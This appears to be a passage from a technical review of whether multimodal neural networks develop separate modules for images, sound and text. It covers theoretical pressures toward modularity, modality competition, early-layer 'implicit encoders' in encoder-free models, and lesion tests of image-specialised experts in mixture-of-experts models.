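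Most multimodal tasks require a network to combine its inputs at some point. One experiment tested where this happens by changing the task so that the network had to combine two of the four channels, either before or after applying the nonlinear functions. When it had to combine them before, the network mixed those two inputs in its first layer and kept four separate channels from then on. When it had to combine them after, it kept the channels separate until the final layer. In both cases, the network mixed the inputs in as few layers as possible.

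Noise strong enough to produce clear modules also made the network less accurate. The number of training examples needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. To learn that an output does not depend on a certain input, a network needs examples that lie close together in every dimension, and such examples become rarer as dimensions are added. The penalty helps a network reach a modular solution but does not remove this need for data.

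### Scarce neurons and connections

A shortage of neurons or connections can also lead parts of a network to take on different functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built recurrent networks from two groups of neurons, with dense connections within each group and an adjustable number between them. In the basic version, each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer also depended on whether each digit was odd or even, so the groups ideally had to share only one bit of information.

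The boundary between the groups was therefore built in, and the experiment tested whether each group would specialise in its own digit. To measure this, the researchers tried to read each digit from each group's activity, disabled one group, and checked how a group's activity changed when only one digit changed. All three measures gave similar results. The groups specialised only weakly even when Q, here a score for how separate their wiring was, exceeded 0.4. By Béna and Goodman's formula, that means fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections between the groups existed. Strong specialisation appeared only when the connections were sparser still. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear networks, likewise finds that building modules into an architecture does not guarantee that they specialise.

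When both groups saw both digits, specialisation was weaker and depended mainly on the number of neurons. It appeared once a group was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Placing a narrow layer between the groups and the output also increased specialisation.

Specialisation also required inputs that differed enough from each other. Béna and Goodman raised the covariance between the two digits by making them identical more often. At high covariance the groups did not specialise, because each digit carried a lot of information about the other. Dorrell and colleagues' condition seems less strict, since it tolerates strong correlation if all the extreme combinations occur, but it applies to the most efficient possible representation, while Béna and Goodman measured what trained networks did.

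They also found stronger specialisation when the two inputs came from different datasets, one of digits and one of letters, which they compare to combining sound and vision. Of these small experiments, this result most directly supports the idea that different kinds of input encourage a split. The comparison is loose, though, because both datasets are images of handwritten characters, and a digit differs much less from a letter than a photograph does from a sentence.

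### Which of these pressures large models have

Dorrell and colleagues point out that two of their constraints have common counterparts in machine learning. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, keeps activities non-negative. But in their theory only the penalty on activity determines whether a representation is modular, and Qian and colleagues found that weight decay alone does not produce modules. Training with only weight decay therefore omits the pressure that these theories rely on, which dropout would supply.

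The assumption that activity is never negative also holds only partly in transformers. The vector that passes from layer to layer can contain negative numbers, so the theory doesn't predict that its individual entries will divide between images and text. The neurons in the feed-forward networks fit the assumption better if their activation function keeps them at or near zero most of the time.

Scarcity is harder to judge in a large model, which has billions of parameters but also far more to do than a network that recognises two digits. Either group in Béna and Goodman's experiment could have handled both digits if it had been large enough. Brown and colleagues found that extra parameters did not close an encoder-free model's gap on images, which suggests that lack of room is not always the main limitation. Mixtures of experts are also under pressure from load balancing, which spreads work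 across the experts and, according to *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025), can hinder their specialisation.

### When one modality crowds out the other

Training may never reach the best possible network, because a network can learn one modality much sooner than the other. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in late-fusion networks, which process each modality in its own encoder and combine the results only at the end. It aims to explain why such networks sometimes do worse than the best network trained on one modality alone.

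In their mathematical model, an example belongs to one of K classes, and each class has a characteristic feature in each modality. Usually either modality is enough to identify the class, but in a small share of examples one of them is not. Before training, the weights are random, and by chance some neurons already align slightly with a useful feature. Early in training, this alignment Γ grows roughly as

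Γ ← Γ + ηAΓ^(q−1), with q ≥ 3

where η is the learning rate and A stays roughly constant. With q = 3, a neuron with twice the alignment grows four times as fast, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. By the time one modality's neurons have learned the feature of a class, the other's have barely moved. The network can now classify nearly all its training examples of that class, and little error remains to drive further learning. A stronger signal in the data improves a modality's chances, but either modality can win, and the result can differ from class to class.

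A network trained on one modality learns its features well because no other modality competes with it. Huang and colleagues prove that joint training also brings the training error to zero, but that with high probability at least one encoder ends up with poor features. They describe that encoder's performance as almost random guessing, which is stronger than what they prove. Their theorem guarantees only that the encoder by itself is wrong on at least 1/K of new examples, where K is the number of classes, whereas random guessing would be wrong on (K − 1)/K of them. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1%, while random guessing would have an error rate of 99%.

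Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained networks to classify items from images, text or both, then tested the jointly trained encoders separately. Each encoder did worse than one trained on its modality alone. The image encoder's accuracy dropped to zero for some classes, including "fabric" and "business", although an image-only network could recognise some of those items.

Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024), in *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how long a network relies on one modality before it starts to use the other. They studied linear networks that start from small random weights and receive two modalities, A and B. With early fusion, where the modalities meet in the first layer, the network learns both almost at once. With later fusion, it learns one modality, stops improving for a while, and then learns the other. If it learns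 A at time t_A and B at time t_B, then in a late-fusion network

t_B / t_A = 1 + (‖Σ_yA‖ − ‖Σ_yB‖) / ‖Σ_yB − Σ_yA Σ_A⁻¹ Σ_AB‖

Σ_yA and Σ_yB measure how strongly each modality correlates with the correct output, Σ_A holds the correlations within A, and Σ_AB holds those between A and B. Suppose each modality is a single number, the correct output is their sum, and A has a variance of 4 and B a variance of 1. If A and B are uncorrelated, the network takes four times as long to learn B as to learn A. The ratio rises to 5 at a correlation of 0.5 and to about 17 at 0.9. If the two are perfectly correlated, the network never learns B. Images and their captions are correlated by design, so the delay between learning one and learning the other could be long.

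Later fusion prolongs the delay because fewer layers are shared. Learning A makes the weights in the shared layers grow, which speeds up learning B. The same trend appeared in nonlinear networks with five layers. Zhang and colleagues gave these networks two pictures of a digit, sometimes with one obscured by noise, and measured how long each network took to learn to classify the digit from each picture alone. Learning from the picture that was obscured more often took 1.3 times as long as learning from the other when fusion was in the first layer, and 6.4 times as long when it was in the fifth.

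In the linear theory, the order in which a network learns modalities depends on how strongly each one correlates with the output, and the modality it learns first sometimes reduces the error less than the other would. The delay in learning the second modality can also become permanent. With too few training examples, a late-fusion network starts to overfit the first modality before it learns the second. If developers then stop training when performance on new data is best, as they often do to prevent overfitting, the second modality remains unused.

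Late fusion can also help, because separate layers can let a network work out difficult features of one modality before combining it with another. In one task, the output was a number from modality A plus a nonlinear combination of two values from modality B. Late-fusion networks always learned the task, while early-fusion networks sometimes got stuck using only the easy number from A.

A network can look modular when it has learned to use only one kind of input. Suppose a model answers questions about pictures mainly from the wording of the question. Disabling its text components ruins the answers, while disabling its image components changes almost nothing. The image components are independent of the text components because the model hardly uses them. Researchers can test for this by checking whether replacing the picture with a blank one lowers performance on questions that require seeing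 the picture, and whether the image components work as well as a network trained on images alone.

### A split between faces and objects

Both the theory and the small experiments suggest that whether a network splits depends on how different its computations are. Different modalities can require different computations, but so can different tasks on the same kind of input. *A tale of two lexica* describes a test of this by Dobs and colleagues, who trained two image-recognition networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each network did worse than the other on the task it had not been trained on, so the features that suited one task suited the other less well.

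That favors separating the tasks within a single network, and Dobs and colleagues also found such a split in a network they trained on both faces and objects. All its inputs were images, so the split did not require several modalities.

Neurons can respond selectively to faces before a network has learned to do anything with faces. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found such neurons in an untrained image network whose weights they had randomly rearranged. Finding face-selective neurons in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that training caused a split. Researchers also have to check that the split was absent before training.

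### What large models should look like if this is right

If these results hold for large models, those models should divide only partly by modality. Information found in only one modality, such as the lighting in a photograph, should be easier to isolate than facts that pictures and captions both express. An image module would therefore have no clear boundary, because concepts that appear in both modalities would involve neurons that also depend on text.

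The division should also change with depth. If training favors separating the inputs, the model should process images and text separately until the task requires both, then combine them in as few layers as possible. The two should therefore stay separate for fewer layers when the task requires combining them early than when it requires this only for the final answer.

Models trained with dropout or a penalty on activity should show clearer divisions between neurons than models trained with weight decay alone. Without dropout or an activity penalty, tests on individual neurons may miss divisions that tests on rotated directions detect. If limited capacity encourages specialisation, a small model should specialise more than a large one trained on the same data.

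Encoder-free models resemble early fusion because images and text share weights from the first layer. They should therefore start to use both modalities sooner than models that combine separate encoders late. This prediction applies only when the separate encoders start from random weights and train together with the rest of the model, because a pretrained image encoder has already learned its features without competition from text.

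The face and object result implies that a model trained only on text should also split if its tasks differ enough. A text-only model is therefore a fair comparison for a multimodal one only if its tasks are equally varied.

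## Models without encoders that build their own

In an encoder-free model, images, sound and text can mix from the first layer. If the theory holds for large models, training should still keep them apart until the task requires combining them. Harwath and colleagues looked for this pattern in two recent models, Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small. They concluded that the early layers of both act as "implicit encoders", doing the work that a separate encoder does in other designs.

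Gemma 4 12B is the clearer case, because Google DeepMind trained it from scratch without encoders. Inkling-Small, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, is a mixture of experts with 42 layers and 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Before an image enters the shared layers, a small four-layer network turns each patch of 40 by 40 pixels into a vector. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) calls this component a "hierarchical patch encoder", so the model is encoder-free only in a loose sense. But the component processes each patch separately, and the shared layers have to relate distant parts of the picture. Inkling-Small's sound input is also more processed than Gemma 4 12B's, since it consists of measurements of the sound's strength in different frequency bands rather than raw samples.

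### Changing the rest of the input

If the early layers encode sound by itself, a recording's representation should stay the same when the accompanying text and image change. Harwath and colleagues gave the models 1,000 recordings of read speech, each with a neutral sentence and an image of a black-to-white gradient. They then ran the same recordings under four other conditions: with an instruction to transcribe the speech, with an instruction to identify the speaker's emotion, with a photograph instead of the gradient, and with both a photograph and the transcription instruction. At each layer, they used CKA to compare the audio tokens' activations with those from the neutral run.

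In Gemma 4 12B, the similarity stayed well above 0.9 until layer 12 of 48, whatever the change, and then fell gradually through the rest of the model. The pattern for images was much the same. For 797 photographs, the researchers compared the image tokens' activations without a caption to those with a matching caption, and to the average over 60 captions of other photographs. The similarity stayed close to 1 until layer 12 and then dropped quickly.

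In Inkling-Small, by contrast, the audio representations hardly changed at any depth, apart from a small dip at layer 14 and a large drop at the last layer. The image representations were almost constant until layer 10 and only slightly sensitive to the text after that. On this evidence alone, the model would seem to keep its modalities separate until almost the last layer.

CKA can miss some kinds of change, however, because it subtracts the average activation before comparing. If an instruction adds the same vector to every recording's representation, the score stays at exactly 1, so a test with one fixed instruction cannot detect a general "transcribe this" signal in the audio tokens. Averaging over 60 captions also hides change, because it cancels whatever is specific to each caption. The comparison that pairs each photograph with its own caption avoids both problems, and it also showed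 little change in Gemma 4 12B before layer 12.

The attention pattern may also contribute to the delay. In both models, five out of every six layers let a token attend only to a window of nearby tokens. Among Gemma 4 12B's first 12 layers, only the sixth and twelfth cover the whole input. This would delay mixing in inputs longer than the window, regardless of what the model had learned, but would not affect shorter inputs.

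### Encoding each modality alone

A representation that changes little might still contain a small amount of information from the other modalities that the model needs. To test this, Harwath and colleagues used a form of activation patching with OmniBench, a set of 1,142 multiple-choice questions, each designed to require both a picture and a sound recording.

For each question, the researchers ran the model separately on the text, the picture and the recording, with padding in place of the missing inputs so that each token kept its usual position. They stopped each run at a chosen layer, joined the three sets of activations in the normal order, and let the model continue from the next layer. No modality could influence another until the activations were joined.

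| Model | Accuracy with joint encoding | When merged at any layer up to about 12 | When merged late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 40.4% | About the same | 25% (chance) |
| Inkling-Small | 43.8% | About the same | About 37% |

So the models lose little or no accuracy on these questions when their modalities cannot interact for the first 12 layers. But the test is not very sensitive. Gemma 4 12B beats chance by only 15.4 percentage points. If it picks evenly among the options when it cannot work out the answer, it can work out about a fifth of the questions, and only those can show whether early mixing matters. With 1,142 questions, sampling error is close to three points either way, so the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points, about a tenth of the model's margin over chance.

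Part of the separation also comes from token order. Gemma 4 12B receives the text of the question first, then the image, then the audio, and each token can draw only on those before it. The text therefore cannot draw on the image or the audio, and the image cannot draw on the audio. This rules out three of the six possible directions of influence between the modalities before training starts. The context tests examined the other three, in which the image draws on the text and the audio draws on the text and the image, so their results reflect something the model learned.

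Late merging could fail for two reasons. From layer 12 onwards, the picture and the recording may need information from the question to be processed properly. Or the merged activations may arrive after the layers that would normally use them. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) provides evidence for the second. Ogata and Nakashima asked Gemma 4 12B whether the thing in a picture was alive, and added heavy noise to the image tokens after one layer at a time. Noise at any layer up to about 22 reduced accuracy to 64.5%, the score for always giving the more common answer. From layer 24, the same noise made almost no difference, and accuracy was at least 95%. By then the information had moved to other tokens, and later layers no longer needed the image tokens. If the model handles OmniBench pictures in the same way, merging after layer 24 would be too late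 for the picture to affect the answer, even if its representation were perfect.

Inkling-Small's 37% needs a different explanation. The model kept nearly two-thirds of its margin over chance even when the modalities could interact only in its last layers. Either those layers are enough to combine them, or many of the questions can be answered from one modality, though they were written to require more than one.

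### Inkling-Small's boundary tokens

Inkling-Small's audio and image representations barely change with context, yet its accuracy falls when the modalities merge after layer 12, so some interaction must occur in the later layers. Harwath and colleagues looked for this interaction by comparing each part of the input when encoded jointly and separately. The image, audio and question tokens stayed similar throughout, but the boundary tokens, which mark where one kind of input ends and another begins, changed sharply after layer 12. The researchers infer that Inkling-Small stores most of its cross-modal information in these tokens.

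This arrangement is plausible because a boundary token has no content of its own to preserve and can draw on everything before it. The architecture might also encourage it. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the Inkling models use a short convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it, so a boundary token automatically receives some information from the end of the preceding segment. But the convolution can do this from the first layer, and the boundary tokens changed only after layer 12, so it can't be the whole explanation.

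The evidence for the boundary tokens' role is a similarity score. Harwath and colleagues did not test whether the model depends on these tokens by overwriting them and checking whether accuracy fell. If the model does depend on them, Inkling-Small has an unusually clear division, with the content of each modality in one set of positions and the combined information in another. But the division is between tokens, and the same layers process both sets.

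### What the early layers compute

The early layers also seem to process sound in the same order as dedicated speech encoders. Harwath and colleagues measured how similar each layer's activity was to several descriptions of the recordings, ranging from plain acoustics to the meaning of whole sentences. The acoustic description was a filterbank, which records how much energy a sound has in each frequency band.

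Gemma 4 12B receives raw audio samples, and its input had little similarity to the filterbank. By layer 3 the similarity had risen to 0.95, so the model had learned something very close to this standard transformation. Similarity to phones, the individual sounds of speech, peaked at layer 8 in Gemma and layer 7 in Inkling-Small. Similarity to words, parts of speech and word meanings peaked at layer 9 in both models. All of these then fell steeply, while similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to rise at layer 10 and stayed high. Three widely used speech encoders show the same progression from acoustics to phones to words, but keep more phonetic information in their later layers.

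Ogata and Nakashima reached a similar conclusion with a different method and also compared designs. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a layer's activity as input, to identify which of 31 concepts a picture or sound represented. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Model and input | Encoder? | Probe accuracy at the input | Peak or later accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
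| Gemma 4 12B, images | No | 8.4% | 95.5% at layer 21 |
| EVE, images | No | 23.5% | 92.6% at layer 23 |
| Fuyu, images | No | 9.7% | 91.3% at layer 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B, audio | No | 5.2% | 87.7% at layer 6, then 36.1% at the end |
| Qwen3-VL, images | Yes | 94.2% | |
| Qwen2-Audio, audio | Yes | 96.8% | Above 97% afterwards |

In models with encoders, the concepts were easy to identify from the start because the encoder had already extracted them, whereas encoder-free models had to extract them in their own layers. The first layers of the encoder-free models most resembled the first layers of DINOv2, a dedicated image encoder, and their later layers resembled its later ones. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, the input from that encoder already matched DINOv2's layer 19 best. Removing fine detail from photographs also changed Gemma 4 12B's representations much more at layer 1 than at layer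 48, as expected if the early layers process edges and textures.

Something similar happened in Chameleon, which receives images as discrete codes. Its probe accuracy peaked at layer 8, and noise in its image tokens stopped having an effect between layers 8 and 11. The depth at which models stop using image tokens therefore varies widely.

The two studies of Gemma 4 12B disagree about where the image encoder ends. Harwath and colleagues place the end at layer 12, where the text starts to affect the image tokens, but Ogata and Nakashima found that concepts became easier to identify until layer 21. Both can be right if the model is still identifying what a picture shows while it takes in information from the text. In that case, no single layer separates an image module from a shared one.

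A longer image stage might also explain why Gemma 4 12B's early layers did poorly on a standard benchmark for image encoders. Harwath and colleagues tested only the first 12 layers. The best of these, layer 10, averaged 58.4 on ten tasks, compared with 73.6 for SigLIP 2 and 70.1 for DINOv2, two dedicated encoders. It did about as well as them on satellite images and textures, but identified breeds of cats and dogs correctly 54% of the time, while both encoders exceeded 92%.

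### A smaller copy of the audio encoder

Harwath and colleagues then asked whether the audio function could exist apart from the rest of the model. They used distillation, in which a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the activity of an existing one (the teacher). The teacher was the first 12 layers of Gemma 4 12B, which have 2.73 billion parameters. The students also had 12 layers but were much narrower, and they started from random weights. They learned to match the teacher layer by layer, using about 8,000 hours of speech and other sounds.

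The table compares the results on some of the tasks in SUPERB, a benchmark for speech encoders. HuBERT Large is a dedicated encoder.

| Network | Keywords, accuracy | Speaker identity, accuracy | Phones, error rate | Transcription, word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, first 12 layers | 96.8% | 85.1% | 11.1% | 9.6% |
| Student, 800 million parameters | 96.7% | 92.4% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
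| Student, 200 million parameters | 97.2% | 86.3% | 10.4% | 12.0% |
| Student, 100 million parameters | 96.9% | 81.7% | 11.3% | 13.0% |
| HuBERT Large | 95.3% | 90.3% | 3.5% | 3.6% |

The 200-million-parameter student is about 7% of the teacher's size. It matches the teacher on most tasks but makes noticeably more transcription errors. Encoding sound therefore takes much less capacity than those 12 layers have, and a network that never receives text or images can do it.

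This result doesn't show that 7% of the teacher's weights encode sound while the other 93% do something else, because the student learned new weights and could have learned the same behaviour from a teacher that spread audio processing across all its parameters. Researchers would have to disable part of the teacher to find an audio module in it. The audio encoder inside Gemma 4 12B is also mediocre at detailed work, making more than twice as many transcription errors as HuBERT Large. The early layers are good at classifying a whole recording but weaker at following it sound by sound.

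### When text changes the image representation

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) seems to conflict with the idea that a model encodes a picture first and consults the text later. The paper studies Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, two vision-language models that can receive the question before the picture, so that image tokens can draw on the question. Most of the pictures show a few coloured shapes, and the questions ask how many shapes have a certain property, whether any do, or which shape is to one side of another.

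The researchers trained probes to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question was about that object. The probes did little better than chance in early layers, but their accuracy rose to a peak in the middle to late layers. When the text contained no question, or only listed the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The text had therefore added information to the image tokens about which object was relevant.

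The mark also affected the answers. Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between an object's activations when it was relevant and when it was not, then added this vector to other objects' activations or subtracted it from the relevant object's. In Qwen2.5-VL, this changed the answer as intended about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for the other two tasks. Vectors from one task mostly worked on the others, and vectors from drawings of shapes worked on photographs. In later layers, asking about an object's shape or colour also made that property more prominent in the object's representation.

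These results conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues found that the text had little effect in early layers, and Harwath and colleagues found a growing effect after layer 12 in Gemma 4 12B. Both findings are consistent with text barely changing the image tokens in early layers and changing them more in later ones.

But the layer numbers aren't comparable. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have separate image encoders, so their first shared layer receives a picture that another network has already processed. The tests also measure different things. A probe can detect a small, consistent mark on one object, while CKA compares the overall arrangement of many examples and might barely register it. This difference matters most for Inkling-Small, whose image tokens appeared almost unaffected by text but could contain the same kind of mark. Running Song and colleagues' probes on Inkling-Small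 would show whether they do.

When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens, Qwen2.5-VL became less confident in the right answer, even if the freeze began in the last few layers. In Gemma 4 12B, noise in the image tokens had almost no effect after layer 24. The choice of measure may not explain this difference. Qwen2.5-VL may use its image tokens in later layers than Gemma does, or a model may need to draw on the image more often to answer a question about one object among several than to answer whether something is alive.

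### Separate processing in shared weights

The experiments on Gemma 4 12B show a stage at which the model processes sound and images almost independently of other inputs. This separation is in the flow of information, and the experiments do not identify a part of the network that handles only sound or only images. Harwath and colleagues point out that the same parameters serve every modality. Disabling the first 12 layers would ruin the model's handling of every kind of input, including text, so there could be no double dissociation between layers.

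Shared weights don't rule out a finer division, however. Suppose that the vectors of image tokens and text tokens lie in two perpendicular subspaces, and let P_I and P_T be the projections onto them. When a layer multiplies a token's vector x by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WP_I)x for an image token, and Wx = (WP_T)x for a text token

Each modality then uses its own part of the matrix. Training could change WP_I without affecting WP_T, even though every weight might contribute to both. The weights themselves would be divided between the modalities, but the division would be visible only after a rotation. If the two subspaces coincided, the same part of the matrix would have to serve both modalities.

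Ogata and Nakashima measured how much these subspaces overlap in Gemma 4 12B. They took the 20 main directions of variation for each modality and averaged the cosines of the angles between them, so 0 means the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 means they are identical. Random subspaces would score 0.061. The overlap between images and text started at 0.06, rose to 0.53 at layer 19, and then fell. Audio stayed mostly separate, with an average overlap of 0.15 with images and 0.14 with text.

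The low overlap in the first layers is necessary for a division of the weights between images and text, but it isn't strong evidence of one. Unrelated directions in a space of 3,840 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and the image and text vectors enter the model through different routes. The researchers also didn't intervene on the subspaces. They could have removed the image directions from the first 12 layers and tested the model on written questions, then removed the text directions instead and tested whether it could still identify what is in a picture.

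The weights in Inkling-Small could also divide in a more obvious way, with sound, images and text going to different experts. Its router sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, alongside two that process every token.

Ogata and Nakashima's comparison shows that the early layers do perceptual processing when no encoder has done it. It does not show that training on several modalities causes the separation, because a model trained on one modality might have a similar stage. Text-only models also process their input in stages. A simple control would be to repeat the context test within a single modality, by placing a paragraph after various unrelated paragraphs and measuring the layer at which its representation starts to vary with them. If that also happened only around layer 12, the late mixing in Gemma 4 12B would be a general property of early layers, not specific to images or sound.

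## Experts that receive mostly images or mostly text

Modules are easy to look for in a mixture of experts, because researchers can record the router's choices and count how many image and text tokens each expert receives. In several multimodal models, hundreds of experts receive almost only image tokens. This looks like the division that the first step of the claim predicts, but the counts measure only activity, so researchers have to check them with lesions.

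### LIMoE and its balancing losses

*Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large mixture of experts for both images and text. Like CLIP, LIMoE learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, but it runs both through the same transformer instead of using a separate network for each. In every expert layer, a router sends each token to one expert, without a label showing whether the token came from an image or text.

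Each expert can process only a fixed number of tokens at once, and the layer skips any that exceed the limit. Without intervention, routers of this kind tend to send all tokens to one expert. Developers prevent this with load balancing, usually by adding a term to the training loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts.

The standard penalties did not work well for LIMoE, which received 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens. The router could bring one of them to within 0.5% of its minimum by spreading the image tokens perfectly while all the text tokens went unprocessed. Mustafa and colleagues therefore added two penalties based on entropy, H, which is higher the more evenly a probability distribution is spread. Let p(x) be the router's distribution over experts for a text token x, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions over all text tokens in a batch. The penalties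 are

local = average of H(p(x)) and global = max(0, log S − H(p̄))

The local penalty pushes the router to choose one expert firmly for each token. On its own, it led the router to send all the text to the same expert. The global penalty corrects this by requiring text as a whole to use at least S experts. With S = 4, this penalty is log 4 ≈ 1.39 if all text goes to one expert, and zero if text spreads evenly over four.

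Experts that specialised in one modality emerged even with only the standard penalties, although the router kept changing which experts it used for text. With the new penalties, the number of text experts depended heavily on S, a setting the designers chose, and was roughly equal to it. In the largest model, which had 32 experts per layer and S set to about 4, three or four experts in each layer handled the text. Some of its image experts specialised further, in hands and eyes, textures, food or doors, for example. In two smaller models with 8 experts per layer, most experts processed both modalities.

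The researchers also tried fixing the division in advance, with 5 experts reserved for text and 27 for images. This version classified 56.8% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, compared with 56.9% for the version without reserved experts. It also trained more stably and did not need the entropy penalties.

The LIMoE paper also describes removing experts from a trained 32-expert model. The model needed only 4 experts for text, which is unsurprising because it had sent few text tokens to the other 28. Its accuracy on images fell as more experts were removed, so LIMoE did depend on its image experts.

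### Counting vision-exclusive experts

Several later studies found similar preferences. *MoTE* (2025) reports experts with clear modality preferences in a model whose training did not condition on modality. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that specialisation was strongest in the early layers, weaker in the middle, and stronger again at the end. The drop from the early to the middle layers fits the theoretical prediction that a network will keep its inputs apart until it has to combine them. *LongCat-Next* (2026) compares a text-only model's routing with that of its multimodally trained counterpart, and reports that some experts in the multimodal model came to prefer images or sound.

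A raw count of tokens can exaggerate these preferences. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lit Up but Not Needed*, gave Qwen3-VL a set of prompts in which image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1. By a raw count, 60% of its experts received less than 5% text, mostly because there was so little text to receive. The researchers therefore calculated each expert's share of the image selections in its layer separately from its share of the text selections. They call an expert e in a layer of E experts vision-exclusive if

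P(e | image) > 10 × P(e | text) and P(e | image) > 1/E

The second condition requires the expert to receive more than an even share of image selections, which is 0.78% with 128 experts. An expert that receives 2% of image selections and 0.1% of text selections is vision-exclusive, because 2% is 20 times 0.1% and more than 0.78%. An expert that receives 0.5% and 0.01% has a stronger preference for images but is not vision-exclusive, because 0.5% is less than 0.78%.

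Ge and colleagues applied this definition to three released models: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a relative of the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B. All three receive images through a separate encoder. Between 3% and 12% of the experts were vision-exclusive. In Qwen3-VL, these experts received 24.8% of all image selections but only 0.6% of text selections.

The counts depend on the inputs. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (Marsili, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also weighted the two modalities equally by sampling the same number of tokens from each. It counted 462 experts in Qwen3-VL for which at most 5% of selections came from text. Ge and colleagues counted 983 with the same threshold but different pictures and texts. In Kimi-VL, Marsili and colleagues saw no strong modality preferences, while Ge and colleagues found 144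 vision-exclusive experts.

### Removing the vision-exclusive experts

Ge and colleagues disabled all of these experts at once to test whether the models need them. In one version, they stopped the router from choosing the experts, so each token went to its next-best options. In the other, they left the routing unchanged and set the experts' output to zero. As a control, they disabled random sets with the same number of experts in each layer.

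The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five vision tests. The tests include questions such as whether an object is present, what colour a small object is, or what a sign says. The last two columns come from a further experiment in which the researchers silenced every routed expert for only image tokens or only text tokens.

| Model | Vision-exclusive experts | Removing these | Removing random experts | Silencing all at image positions | Silencing all at text positions |
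|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 727 (11.8%) | −0.8 | −2.4 | −3.0 | −45.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 144 (8.7%) | +1.8 | +0.2 | −2.0 | −37.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 123 (3.2%) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −25.5 | −37.0 |

Removing the vision-exclusive experts lowered test scores no more than removing random ones, and in Qwen3-VL it lowered them less. Both versions of the lesion led to the same conclusion for that model. Each test had only about 120 questions, so one question was worth almost a point and small losses could have gone unnoticed. Gemma 4 26B lost 5.8 points on one of the five tests, more than sampling error would easily explain. Still, if Qwen3-VL had been able to process images only through its 727 vision-exclusive experts, removing them would have had an obvious effect.

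Removing the text-exclusive experts did not reveal a text module either. Qwen3-VL has 213 of them, defined in the same way as the vision-exclusive experts but for text. Without them, the model was less confident at recognising something from a caption, but its accuracy stayed at or close to 100%. Its accuracy at recognising shapes from the computer code that draws them fell from 87.5% to 79.2%. It fell by the same amount when the researchers instead removed a random set of experts, equal in number to the vision-exclusive ones. There is therefore no sign of a double dissociation between the two groups.

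### Lesions limited to image or text positions

An ordinary lesion removes an expert wherever the model uses it. In a vision-language model, the same expert may process parts of the picture, words in the question and the answer as the model writes it. If removing the expert causes errors, we can't tell which of these uses mattered. Ge and colleagues separated image from text processing with "scoped lesions", which remove an expert only at image positions or only at text positions. Text positions include the question, the generated answer and the markers around the image.

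The 16 experts that receive the most image tokens in each layer of Qwen3-VL total 768. Of these, 344 are vision-exclusive and 424 also process text. The two groups account for similar shares of expert selections for image tokens, at 16.5% and 17.7%. Removing the 344 vision-exclusive experts lowered scores across eight vision tests by 0.7 points, while removing the 424 dual-use experts lowered them by 31.5 points.

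Removing the dual-use experts only at image positions lowered the score by 1.0 point, while removing them only at text positions lowered it by 30.0. The lesion at text positions also lowered the score on school science questions without pictures by 22 points. The model needs these experts to handle the question and produce an answer, whether or not there is an image. Without scoped lesions, one might conclude that they matter mainly for processing images.

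The drops of 37 to 45 points in the last column of the table are less informative. With all its experts silenced at text positions, Qwen3-VL answered 50.8% of the yes/no questions and 26% of the science questions correctly, which is close to guessing. Damage that severe would ruin almost any task, so these drops are not specific evidence about vision.

The small effect at image positions is more surprising. Qwen3-VL has no shared experts that stay active, so silencing its routed experts removes the whole feed-forward stage for image tokens in all 48 layers, and only attention can still change their vectors. Yet the score drops by just 3 points. A likely reason is that the separate encoder has already made the content of a picture easy to identify, as Ogata and Nakashima's probes showed, so the shared layers have much less processing to do.

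The same explanation does not work for Gemma 4 26B, which also has an encoder but lost 25.5 points, even though a dense feed-forward network in each layer stayed active. Ge and colleagues do not explain this difference. Gemma 4 26B represents a picture with at most 280 tokens, compared with 1,280 in Qwen3-VL and 1,024 in Kimi-VL. Each token may therefore hold more information that later layers have to extract, which could explain the difference, but this has not been tested.

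Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL depend only weakly on their experts at image positions, except when reading text in images. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, silencing all experts at those positions lowered Qwen3-VL's score by 11.7 points, Kimi-VL's by 16.7 and Gemma 4 26B's by 55. Reading may need more processing after the encoder than recognising an object does. Brown and colleagues also found that encoder-free models were furthest behind on reading.

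LIMoE differs from these models in two ways that could explain why it needed its image experts. It has no separate encoder, and pictures and captions never exchange information inside the network, so all processing of a picture has to happen at image positions. The lack of a separate encoder might by itself make a mixture-of-experts model depend on its image experts, so the results from Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL may not apply to models without one.

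### What the exclusive experts respond to

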